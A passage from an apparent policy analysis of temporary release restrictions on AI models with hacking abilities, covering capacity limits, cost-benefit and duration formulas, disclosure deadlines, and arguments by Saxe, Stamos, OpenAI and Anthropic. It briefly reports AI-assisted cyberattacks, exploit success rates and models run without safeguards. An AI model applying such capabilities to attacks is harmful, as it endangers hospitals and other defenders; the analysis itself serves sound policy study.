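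A shortage of responders is a reason to make a restriction stricter, because fewer cases will then reach them. But if reviewers are in short supply, that is usually a reason to simplify the restriction, since every extra check adds to their queue and delays legitimate users. For example, a developer that responds to a wave of attacks by demanding more paperwork from security researchers could easily overload its own vetting staff and delay researchers who would have helped.

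### Capacity can grow

Critics can object that capacity can be expanded, and that this is a better response to overload. Governments and companies are trying to do this. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a national clearing house for software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five industry projects to help open-source maintainers, all announced within about two months.

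Better filtering is often cheaper than more staff. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This moved work from maintainers, who are often volunteers, to two companies with far more money, and no one lost access to a model.

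The gains from expanding capacity can be large. In the queue above, doubling capacity to 200 would clear the backlog of 2,000 in about 17 weeks instead of 100. Even if the new capacity took a year to arrive, the team would finish after about 60 weeks. Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which AI finds flaws eight times faster than before. When repair capacity doubled, a measure of how far break-ins spread fell from 0.84 to 0.59. This is a substantial improvement, but much of the damage remains.

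But expanding capacity takes time. Security agencies have to clear new staff, and Ee and Kraprayoon warn that training skilled people could take years. Government testers also compete with private companies that pay much better. The objection therefore supports loosening a limit as capacity grows, but it is a poor reason to have no limit in the meantime. During the restriction, the people who set the limit can also check whether responders are able to handle more cases per week than when it began.

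If capacity doesn't grow, a restriction will not achieve much. A team with room for 20 extra cases a week can handle only about 520 in six months. If a new model is going to expose 5,000 flaws, a delay of that length gives the team time to handle roughly a tenth of them.

### Capacity differs between places

A single figure for capacity can hide large differences. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of its US counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The differences between companies are probably larger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. These organisations may have been safe mostly because human attackers were scarce and had better targets.

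Suppose ten sectors can each handle 100 cases a week. A total of 800 cases a week is within their combined capacity of 1,000. But if 300 of those cases fall on hospitals, the hospitals' backlog grows by 200 a week while security teams at banks have time to spare. The banks' staff may be unable to help because they don't know how hospital systems work or don't have permission to touch them.

Stucke tested how much such sharing could help at five software organisations, assuming that each team could use a quarter of its capacity for critical issues. At Qt, which makes tools for building applications, teams working alone could handle only 12.8% of their critical issues. Letting them borrow people with relevant experience from other teams raised this to 98.1%. At MariaDB, a database project, the figure stayed at 14.2% even with borrowing, because the possible helpers had no spare capacity either.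 A total for the whole organisation would not have shown this difference.

It seems most sensible for a developer to set its limit by the capacity of the sectors whose failure would do immediate and widespread harm. Ee and Kraprayoon would put energy, water, transport and communications first, and hospitals have a strong claim too. Setting the limit by the weakest organisation would make everyone wait for a company that may never catch up, while setting it by the average would leave hospitals overwhelmed. Weaker organisations outside the priority sectors would need direct help, because restricting a release is an inefficient way to protect them.

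Releasing a model country by country, as OpenAI did with its biology model GPT-Rosalind, does not solve the problem either. The developer controls only where the users are, so a cyberattacker in a well-prepared country can still attack a hospital in a badly prepared one, where responders have less capacity to handle the harm.

### A count of cases ignores how serious they are

A target in cases per week counts forty stolen passwords the same as forty hospitals without working computers. Measuring capacity in hours of work helps a little, since serious attacks usually take longer to deal with, but the hours don't always match the harm. A maintainer may need ten minutes to fix a flaw that threatens millions of machines and a week to fix one that threatens nobody.

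Responders can reduce the problem by taking the most serious cases first. Stucke replayed the Apache and Mozilla records in order of severity, with the same total capacity, and found that critical issues would have waited an average of 227 fewer days at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla. This makes a moderate overload more tolerable, because the delays fall on less serious cases.

But organisations don't always follow such an order. At Apache, an issue's official priority predicted whether people would resolve it quickly about as well as chance. Sorting also uses some of the scarce capacity. Stenberg has to study a report before he knows how serious it is, so putting serious flaws first saves him little of his most time-consuming work. Faghani's model assumes that once reports exceed what the sorters can handle, dangerous flaws increasingly wait behind harmless ones. If this is right, severity-first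 ordering works best when responders are near their limit and fails when they are far beyond it.

A backlog can become so large that reviewers give up on part of it. Resilient Cyber reports that the US standards agency NIST, which runs a public database of software flaws, marked about 29,000 waiting records as "Not Scheduled". This shortens the official queue but doesn't remove the flaws.

A capacity target also allows harm that responders can handle but victims still suffer. A team that deals promptly with 80 break-ins a week is within its limit, but there are still more than 4,000 victims a year. Catastrophic attacks would still need a separate, much stricter limit. The target could also weight each case by the damage it does, but the people setting the limit would then already be doing much of a cost-benefit analysis.

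## The case for balancing costs against benefits

Supporters of balancing count a limit's burden on legitimate users as well as the misuse it prevents. They want the limit that minimizes the sum of that burden and the harm from the remaining misuse.

The marginal rule for finding that limit is to keep tightening as long as the next step prevents more harm than it costs, and to stop when the two are equal.

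### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction of strictness s leaves misuse harm of 100e^(−s) and costs legitimate users 10s, both in millions of dollars a year. Raising s by one then removes about 63% of the remaining harm and costs those users another $10 million a year.

| Strictness | Remaining harm | Cost to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 10 | 46.8 |
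| 2.3 | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 50 | 50.7 |
| 6.9 | 0.1 | 69 | 69.1 |

At strictness s, tightening the limits slightly prevents harm at a rate of $100e^(−s) million per unit of strictness and costs users $10 million per unit. The two rates are equal when e^(−s) = 1/10, so the best setting is s = ln 10, or about 2.3. This leaves $10 million of harm a year. Raising s to 6.9 would prevent nearly all of that harm but cost users another $46 million.

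If the model were ten times as dangerous, the best setting would be 4.6. The restriction would then prevent 99% of the harm instead of 90%, but the remaining harm would still be $10 million. With curves of this shape, the tolerated harm depends only on the cost of a further step, so cheaper safeguards are a reason to be stricter. If a better classifier with fewer false refusals halved that cost, the best setting for the original model would rise from 2.3 to 3, and the tolerated harm would fall to $5 million.

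### How long a restriction should last

The marginal rule also gives a length. Suppose a restriction at first prevents harm worth A a month, and this protection fades at rate k as substitutes spread, so that after t months it prevents Ae^(−kt). Delay costs legitimate users K a month. A restriction of T months then has a net gain of:

(A/k)(1 − e^(−kT)) − KT

Another month is worth having only while Ae^(−kT) is greater than K, so the restriction should end at:

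T = ln(A/K)/k

There should be no restriction if it would initially prevent no more harm than it costs (A ≤ K). If it would initially prevent four times as much harm as it costs (A = 4K), and attackers take eight months on average to find a substitute (k = 1/8), it should last 8 × ln 4, or about 11 months. If attackers take only four months, it should last about 5.5 months. Commey's baseline assumption for skilled attackers, 1.05 years, would give about 17 months.

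Keeping a restriction too long can lose much of the gain. In the eight-month case, a restriction that ends on time gains 12.9K, while one that lasts two years gains only 6.4K. If it lasts longer than about 31 months, the public would have been better off with no restriction.

The formula works when substitutes reach attackers gradually, or when the developer has to fix the date in advance. Sometimes a single event removes the protection all at once, such as a rival publishing an equally capable open-weight model. The developer can then do better by keeping the restriction until that event and lifting it immediately afterwards. If the rival's model takes eight months on average to appear, the expected gain is 24K, almost double the gain from the best fixed date.

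A restriction also gives defenders time to make repairs, which remain useful after it ends. If each month of delay allows repairs worth R, the net cost of a month falls to K − R, and the best length becomes ln(A/(K − R))/k. If R is half of K, the best length rises from 11 months to almost 17.

### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Software security has long used a delay of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's vendor first and the public later. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long the delay should be. A coordinator sets a deadline for disclosure, and the vendor, knowing it, decides when to release a patch. Immediate disclosure exposes users before a patch exists, while indefinite secrecy lets the vendor put off the patch as other people discover the flaw. The best deadline gives the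 vendor enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make it work quickly.

The duration formula includes no such incentive, because it treats the defenders' speed as given. If defenders work faster under a deadline, a developer may slow them down by extending a restriction whenever they fall behind.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, apply the same idea to AI model releases. They argue that the usual 90-day disclosure deadline for software flaws worked because attackers seldom knew of the flaw already and needed time to turn a published patch into an attack. AI undermines both conditions, so the AI developer has to give defenders a head start through a defender-first window.

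In the model, each side attempts one step a week. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes about nine more weeks to reach every machine. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. An attacker using Mythos Preview has an estimated 26% chance of successfully writing an exploit in a given week, up from 14% with Anthropic's previous model. The developer weighs the damage to defenders against a fixed cost for each week of delay. The best head start for defenders is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-week head start lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 a week.

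The 24-week figure is a poor guide to policy. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start beats both extremes. They took the success rates from five simulated experts, all run on the same AI model, and assumed that attackers never find a substitute during the head start. The finding that some head start is better than none is more robust. It held in 95% of simulations for Mythos Preview when the success rates varied.

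### The value of waiting

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses a similar choice, whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, when they know more, but development can't be undone.

Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 90% chance of bringing a net benefit of $20 million and a 10% chance of doing net harm of $100 million. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 million on average, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if six months of testing would show which case is true, the developer could wait and publish only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = $18 million on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $10 million.

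That $10 million is the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, where E means the average over all possibilities:

option value = E[value of the better choice once the facts are known] − value of the choice that looks better now

Option value is never negative, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk. But it is zero if waiting produces no new information. A company that holds back a model's weights for six months gains no option value if it doesn't test the model or learn anything from elsewhere in that time.

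Waiting is less valuable for a hosted model because its developer can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. This doesn't hold if someone could do irreversible harm with the model first. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when patients die while a restriction holds up a treatment. The OECD notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents.

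How much people learn from a delay depends on where the information comes from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) says that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops a piece of land. Laboratory trials of how much a model helps novices provide this kind of information, because a developer can run them before release. But nobody can fully observe how criminals will use a model until they have it. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) found that faster adoption is generally better if people learn about harms mainly through use.

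Releasing a model gradually allows both kinds of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that is more willing to take risks than the public and may know more than its regulator. They find that the regulator best guards against the worst case by capping how fast the technology spreads and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about risks over time. In their model, if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Both papers model new technology in general, so they support admitting users in stages but can't show how long each stage should last.

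### A cap or a price

A developer that weighs the costs and benefits itself will probably set limits that are too lenient, because other people suffer most of the harm. If the developer in the worked example counted only a fifth of the harm but the whole cost of restriction, it would choose a strictness of ln 2, or about 0.7. That would leave $50 million of harm a year instead of $10 million.

A government could correct this with a cap on misuse, or with a price, such as a charge for each misuse that a model assists. With perfect information the two would lead to the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which is better when the government is unsure what control will cost. Applied to misuse, his result is:

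advantage of a price over a cap = σ²(C″ + B″)/(2C″²)

Here σ² is the uncertainty about the cost of preventing one more misuse, and C″ is how fast that cost rises as the developer prevents more. B″ is how fast the benefit of preventing one more misuse changes, which is negative because the benefit falls. A cap is therefore better exactly when this benefit falls faster than the cost rises.

Suppose that, at the target level, preventing one more misuse is expected to cost $10,000 but could cost either $8,000 or $12,000, and that this cost rises by $1,000 with each further misuse prevented. A developer charged $10,000 per misuse will prevent two fewer misuses than the target if costs are high and two more if they are low. If the benefit of preventing another misuse falls by $500 with each one prevented, this flexibility makes the charge better than a cap by $1,000 on average. If the benefit falls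 by $3,000 each time, missing the target does more damage, and the cap is better by $4,000 on average.

So a price is better suited to fraud, where the thousandth case does about as much harm as the first, while a cap is better where a few extra cases would overwhelm responders. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering to pay for flights might bring too few, so it is safer to order the number required. He suspected that planners would often prefer fixed quantities because they are better at preventing very bad mistakes. Charging for AI misuse also poses a practical problem, because someone has to trace each attack to a particular model.

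*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) considers a regulator that knows the average harm per use but not whether the keenest users do more harm than others. In that case, a ceiling on each person's use has the best worst-case result, even compared with complicated taxes. If the regulator knows how harm varies with demand, a uniform tax can be better. The first result supports caps on use per account when a developer can't yet tell which heavy users are dangerous.

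### When balancing leads to the other two targets

Under the near-zero and capacity targets, the best restriction is the cheapest one that keeps harm within a fixed limit. Balancing puts a price on harm instead, but every fixed limit also implies a price. In the worked example, holding harm to $0.1 million means tightening the restriction until a further step would cost users $100 for every dollar of harm it prevents. Someone who chooses that limit treats harm as 100 times worse than the estimate. That may be reasonable if the estimate leaves something out, but they should be able to say what it omits.

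Balancing costs against benefits can lead to near-zero misuse when a single misuse does enough damage. The best setting in the worked example leaves $10 million of expected harm a year. If each misuse does $100,000 of damage, that allows 100 misuses a year. If each does $10 billion, it allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a misuse each year. For an attack that kills a million people, with each death counted as a $10 million loss, the allowed chance is 1 in a million a year. This last figure assumes the cost of tightening the limits stays equally low, which is doubtful because at some point the only stricter step is to withhold the model entirely.

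If the harm per case jumps once responders reach capacity, balancing costs against benefits can justify setting the limit at that capacity. Suppose a case does $10,000 of damage while responders can keep up and $200,000 once they can't, and preventing a case costs users $50,000. The benefit then exceeds the cost only for cases above capacity, so the limit should prevent only those.

In the earlier queue, harm rises smoothly, so the best limit is somewhat below capacity. For a team that can handle 100 cases a week, one more case per week adds 0.25 open cases on average when 80 arrive each week, and 4 when 95 arrive. If harm is proportional to the number of open cases, a sixteenfold rise in the cost of prevention would move the best limit only from 80 to 95. Where overload is the main danger, a capacity target therefore gives nearly the same result as balancing costs against benefits, and it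 requires much less information about costs.

Environmental regulators have often had to settle for approximations of this kind. Baumol and Oates wrote in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971) that taxes equal to the damage from pollution had rarely proved feasible, because the money value of the damage is too hard to estimate. They proposed choosing a standard first and then setting charges high enough to meet it.

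### Unknown probabilities

Balancing costs against benefits requires estimates of harm that nobody can make with confidence. In the duration formula with eight-month substitutes, overestimating the harm prevented by a factor of ten makes a restriction 18 months too long. If the true ratio of A to K could be anywhere between 0.4 and 40, the right length could be from zero to 29 months.

Supporters can reply that even rough estimates show whether to be stricter or more lenient. In the worked example, suppose the harm without a restriction could be either $10 million or $1 billion a year. A developer that plans for $100 million will choose a strictness of 2.3. Compared with the best choice, this costs an extra $14 million if the true figure is $10 million, and an extra $67 million if it is $1 billion. If the two cases are equally likely, the average harm is $505 million and the best strictness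 is about 3.9. Uncertainty about the size of the harm is therefore a reason to be stricter than a mid-range guess would suggest, at least until testing narrows the range.

Lohn and Jackson (2022) make a more modest case for simple models of cyberattack in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* They consider the numbers too uncertain for precise answers, but think that writing down the assumptions helps people argue about the right ones. This seems the best defence of the duration formula too. Two people who disagree about whether a restriction should last six months or two years can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about substitutes, the size of the harm, or the cost of delay.

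### Extreme losses

For catastrophes, the whole answer can depend on the least certain number. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which would justify a very expensive restriction. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only $10 million a year. Experience with ordinary misuse can't tell a developer which figure is closer. Pricing the loss is also controversial, and some people would reject any finite price for human extinction. Formulas can't settle the price, since they may need it as an input, as Commey's welfare model does with the social value of a catastrophe.

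A government could combine the targets by setting a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe and balancing costs against benefits only among restrictions that keep the probability below it. This makes balancing somewhat less appealing, since someone has to choose the ceiling without a formula. The ceiling should also cover any catastrophic risk from withholding the model, such as a natural pandemic made worse by slower defences.

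### Who bears the costs

A limit can have the lowest total cost and still be unfair. Suppose loosening a restriction would be worth $2 to each of 10 million users but would lead to break-ins that cost 100 small firms $150,000 each. The users gain $20 million and the firms lose $15 million, so balancing favours the looser limit. But the firms did not agree to pay for the users' convenience, and a loss of that size could put some of them out of business.

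Economists often reply that the winners could compensate the losers. In this case, a charge of $1.50 per user would cover the firms' losses and still leave every user better off. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly for AI taxes, on the grounds that the people AI harms are usually not those who profit from it. Its examples include workers AI replaces and residents near data centres who pay higher electricity bills. A government could also use the revenue to help victims of AI-assisted crime.

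Compensation answers the objection only if somebody pays it, and a government may have no way to identify the victims. Compensation also can't help people who die because a hospital's computers are down. Someone who wants to balance fairly could give extra weight to losses that fall on poor or vulnerable people. In the example above, counting each dollar the firms lose as $1.50 would raise their loss to $22.5 million and reverse the conclusion.

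## The case for light limits and wide access

Many security professionals think most temporary limits on AI models' hacking abilities are too strict. They accept that a model that finds software flaws will help some attackers. But they expect it to help defenders more, so they think keeping it from most defenders makes everyone less safe.

### Saxe's argument

Joshua Saxe founded the team at Meta that tests how well AI models can hack. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that because attackers and defenders can use the same model, the effect of a release depends on which side adopts it faster and uses it better. He expects defenders to have the advantage because there are far more of them and they have far more of the chips that run AI. They also control the software under attack and can check it before releasing it.

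Defenders also have more room to improve. Saxe says that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, as companies discover when they hire testers to try. If such a team succeeds 95% of the time, a better tool can add at most five percentage points, while a better defence could take away far more. This argument is weaker if AI also lets the team attack more targets. At the same success rate, a team that goes from 10 targets a year to 100 would break into about 95 instead of 9 or 10.

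Saxe also argues that restricting hosted models would mostly affect defenders, because he expects attackers to rely mainly on open-weight models. Those are only a few months behind hosted models, and attackers can strip out their safety training and fine-tune them for hacking, whereas staff watch for abuse on hosted models and ban accounts. He would make hosted models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response.

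Some capable attackers do use monitored models. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, according to Just Security. Anthropic exposed the campaign and only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, so the case also partly supports Saxe's faith in monitoring.

Saxe's other evidence is that he saw no sign of the expected wave of attacks in June 2026. He argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI tools should have caused a burst of break-ins. Later reports have weakened this claim. In July the security company Sysdig reported what appeared to be the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent, and in November OpenAI reported more attempts at misuse. Saxe himself later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast,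 that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and he wants a new organisation to track it.

Saxe also points out that people raised the same fears about strong encryption in the 1990s and later about Metasploit, a toolkit for testing and carrying out attacks. He thinks openness proved to be the right choice each time. But these tools needed a fairly skilled operator, while an AI agent can do much of the work itself.

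Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he fears that much of the democratic world's software will otherwise run on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. This part of his case is weaker, because the monitoring and rapid response he relies on for hosted models don't work on downloaded ones. He accepts that attackers would gain, but considers dependence on Chinese models a much larger risk. He doesn't estimate the size of either risk.

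### Stamos and the June suspension

After a US export directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The dispute was about proofs of concept, which are short programs showing that a flaw can be exploited. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the research that had alarmed officials. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but fixed the same code when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the fixes. Programmers need this help to check a patch, so she thinks removing the ability would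 make the model worse at defence.

Stamos and the other signatories argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 had the same ability, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos also distinguished Fable 5 from the Mythos models, which could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack without human help. Before the suspension, only vetted members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos. His criticism of the suspension is therefore compatible with a strict limit on the most dangerous abilities.

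Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the suspension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The letter shows that many experts agreed with him, though it can't show how many did not. Stamos is an executive at an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in access as well as relevant expertise.

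### Repair as the bottleneck

Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, wants policymakers to look beyond model restrictions and help defenders fix software flaws. By late May 2026, Project Glasswing had found about 23,000 possible flaws in open-source projects, of which 1,587 were confirmed as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75. The median time to completely fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit had risen from 32 to 43 days.

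Aspen Digital wants CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to publish a catalogue of useful models and the software that connects them to tools. The agency would also provide worked examples and train people to judge the results. Like Saxe, Aspen Digital believes defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, but it warns that these advantages don't help until someone knows how to use them.

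If repair is the bottleneck, giving many more people a tool that finds flaws could add to the maintainers' backlog. Aspen Digital recognises this danger and would supply training and help with sorting the flaws alongside the models. But that help takes time to set up, so the same evidence could support a short restriction while governments and companies arrange it.

### Controlled acceleration

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes "controlled acceleration", which means giving trusted defenders advanced abilities quickly while keeping the means to detect misuse and intervene. Under this approach, users must accept more vetting and monitoring for models that will do more. OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting access to a few chosen organisations.

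In August 2026 OpenAI expanded this approach through Daybreak, a two-tier programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
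| Daybreak Blue, for most approved defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red, for approved specialists | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue is meant for common defensive work that the ordinary safeguards can block, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. It is almost as strict as ordinary access for the most dangerous requests. Some researchers complain that this strictness leaves them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

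In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing, mostly ones where a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that no developer was known to have safeguards strong enough for general release. But Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would need the most advanced tools.

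If that means at least 200,000, Anthropic's 200 partners were no more than 0.1% of those who would need access. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is about 1% on the same count. The comparison is rough, because the dates and models differ and one software vendor may protect millions of people. Still, OpenAI's scheme also fell far short of reaching everyone who might need it.

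The two approaches look more alike for the strongest models. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, first to a small group of vetted customers. The same day, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, 87 days after announcing that model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Under controlled acceleration, the newest abilities may still go to a few defenders first, but access is supposed to widen within weeks or months.

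### What the critics would accept

None of these critics gives a numerical target, but their arguments imply different targets. Saxe asks whether defenders gain more than attackers, which is a way of weighing benefits against harms. He relies on detection and response, so he accepts that some misuse will happen before anyone stops it. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence supported doing so, but he doesn't say how many extra break-ins would persuade him.

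Stamos's argument implies that a government should limit added risk, restricting a model only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. This avoids pointless restrictions, but it can let the total risk climb. Suppose each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one already available. If regulators dismiss 10% as too little to matter, they will approve every release, and after ten releases the best model will be about 2.6 times as useful to attackers as the best one was at the start.

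Aspen Digital's emphasis on repair best fits a capacity target. OpenAI varies its target by user tier. It tries to block nearly all advanced requests from ordinary users, but accepts more risk from approved specialists because their work helps defence.

Other critics objected more to the procedure than to the strictness of the limits. Senator Mark Warner criticised the June suspension but said export limits on AI models might sometimes be justified under clear and consistent rules, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

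Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, objects that restrictions at best delay determined hackers. Temporary restrictions are only meant to cause delay, so to prove that one is too strict, critics need to show that the delay is too short to be useful or that defenders lose more from it than attackers do.

### Weak organisations and unskilled attackers

Saxe compares attackers and defenders as whole groups, but the organisations in most danger may be the last to benefit. OpenAI says that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate its advanced cyber models themselves. It plans to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries, and in September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that automated attacks will exploit the organisations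 that have neglected security for years.

A fall in total attacks could hide a rise in attacks on poorly staffed organisations. Suppose well-staffed companies and poorly staffed hospitals each suffer 50 successful attacks a week. If wide access cuts the attacks on companies to 25 but raises those on hospitals to 60, the total falls from 100 to 85 and the average organisation is safer.

Many of the repairs Saxe wants most don't require an advanced model. They would fix problems such as exposed administrator pages, missing two-factor authentication and out-of-date software, which organisations have known about for years but lacked the time or money to address. Saxe hopes that each security engineer will eventually direct a hundred AI agents that do this work, but he admits that building reliable products for it will take a lot of innovation. Attackers may not need to wait for such products.

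Wide access may also help unskilled attackers most. Saxe points out that skilled teams can already break in almost anywhere, but people who currently fail have much more room to improve. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees that strong hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious people, but also notes that AI is lowering the barriers for them. A novice can use an open-weight model too, though setting one up takes more skill than opening an account. Supporters of wide access can reply that monitoring probably catches novices most easily, which is a good argument for monitored access but not for publishing weights.

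### Why the argument may not carry over to biology

Most of Saxe's premises are specific to computer security. Software companies can send a patch to millions of machines, while a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Outnumbering attackers helps defenders less when each defence takes that long.

A model may add little to what skilled hackers can do, since they can already break into most networks. But very few people can make a pandemic pathogen, and a model that helped more people do so could greatly increase the danger.

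Tightening limits when the evidence changes, as Saxe is willing to do, also works better for hacking than for engineered pandemics, where the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. The argument about substitutes partly applies to biology, since restricting a hosted model will achieve little if an open-weight model already gives the same help. But that is a reason to be more careful about publishing weights, which is the opposite of Saxe's advice for cybersecurity.

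### Facts that would make the advocates right

Suppose there are b successful attacks a week under a restriction. Wide access would add a attacks, but the extra defenders who get the model would prevent a share r of the new total. Wide access then reduces attacks if:

(b + a)(1 − r) < b, or r > a/(a + b)

If there are 100 attacks a week under the restriction and wide access adds 10, the extra defenders would have to prevent more than about 9% of those 110 for wide access to reduce attacks. Repairs by organisations that already have access don't count towards r, because they would happen anyway. Stamos and Saxe would be right if a is small, either because attackers already have good substitutes or because monitoring stops most of those who try the hosted model. They would also be right if a is larger but the excluded defenders would fix enough flaws to outweigh it. The objection about weak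 organisations would be answered only if the inequality held for hospitals and utilities as well as for the total, and for damage as well as the number of attacks.

OpenAI could use its subsidised access to measure part of this. If more utilities apply than it can help at once, it could choose at random which go first, then hire testers six months later to try to break into both groups' systems. If the testers succeeded much less often at the utilities with access, that would be good evidence for a large r among the defenders that Saxe's critics worry about most. If they got in just as often, access alone would not be protecting these organisations.

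## Whether a restriction delays attackers more than defenders

A restriction delays only people who can't get a similar ability elsewhere. If a criminal group can download a substitute next month while a hospital's security staff wait a year for permission to use the original, the restriction delays the hospital more. Commey built a mathematical model to compare these delays and work out when they justify holding back an AI model.

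### Three groups and four policies

The mathematical model has three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might respond to a developer's restrictions on its AI model by stealing it, copying it, buying access through a middleman or switching to a rival's model. Opportunistic attackers have few of these options, but their numbers grow as access gets cheaper and easier. Defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that would use the AI model to protect software.

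The developer chooses one of four policies:

- Controlled access: the developer keeps the AI model hosted and decides who may use it.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the AI model immediately, and the developer publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately with default safeguards, which skilled attackers can remove.
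- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

The window ends with published weights, which is a bigger step than Anthropic's plan to release hosted models of the Mythos class later.

Commey ranks the policies by welfare:

welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harm − one-time loss

Part of the harm is misuse by opportunistic attackers. The rest depends on how far skilled attackers' abilities exceed the defenders', and it grows at an increasing rate as that gap widens. The one-time loss is included mainly because nobody can recall published weights. The baseline discount rate is high, at 35% a year, so harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today. This makes postponing a loss look attractive.

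### Who has access for longer

Under a restriction, skilled attackers find a substitute after a random time, at an average rate of s per year, and defenders do so at a rate of d. The average waits are 1/s and 1/d years. With the baseline values of s = 0.95 and d = 0.70, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. If an attacker has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates for those routes add up. For example, a group that could steal an AI model in two years on average (a rate of 0.5) or get a rival's in one year (a rate of 1) has s = 1.5, so its average wait is eight months.

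Someone who finds a substitute after t years has access from then on, which is worth e^(−ρt)/ρ years at discount rate ρ. Averaging over all possible waits gives:

attackers' access time = s/(ρ(s + ρ))

defenders' access time = d/(ρ(d + ρ))

The two formulas have the same form and both increase with the rate, so skilled attackers have more access time than defenders exactly when their rate, s, is greater than the defenders' rate, d. With the baseline numbers, skilled attackers have about 2.09 discounted years of access under a restriction, and defenders have about 1.90.

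That alone doesn't justify release. Publishing the weights would give everyone the maximum 2.86 years of access, so defenders would gain 0.95 years and skilled attackers 0.77. If a year of access lets attackers do 1.3 times as much harm as it lets defenders prevent, release does more harm than good even before counting other effects. Opportunistic attackers who would never have found a substitute gain all 2.86 years, and the weights stay public permanently.

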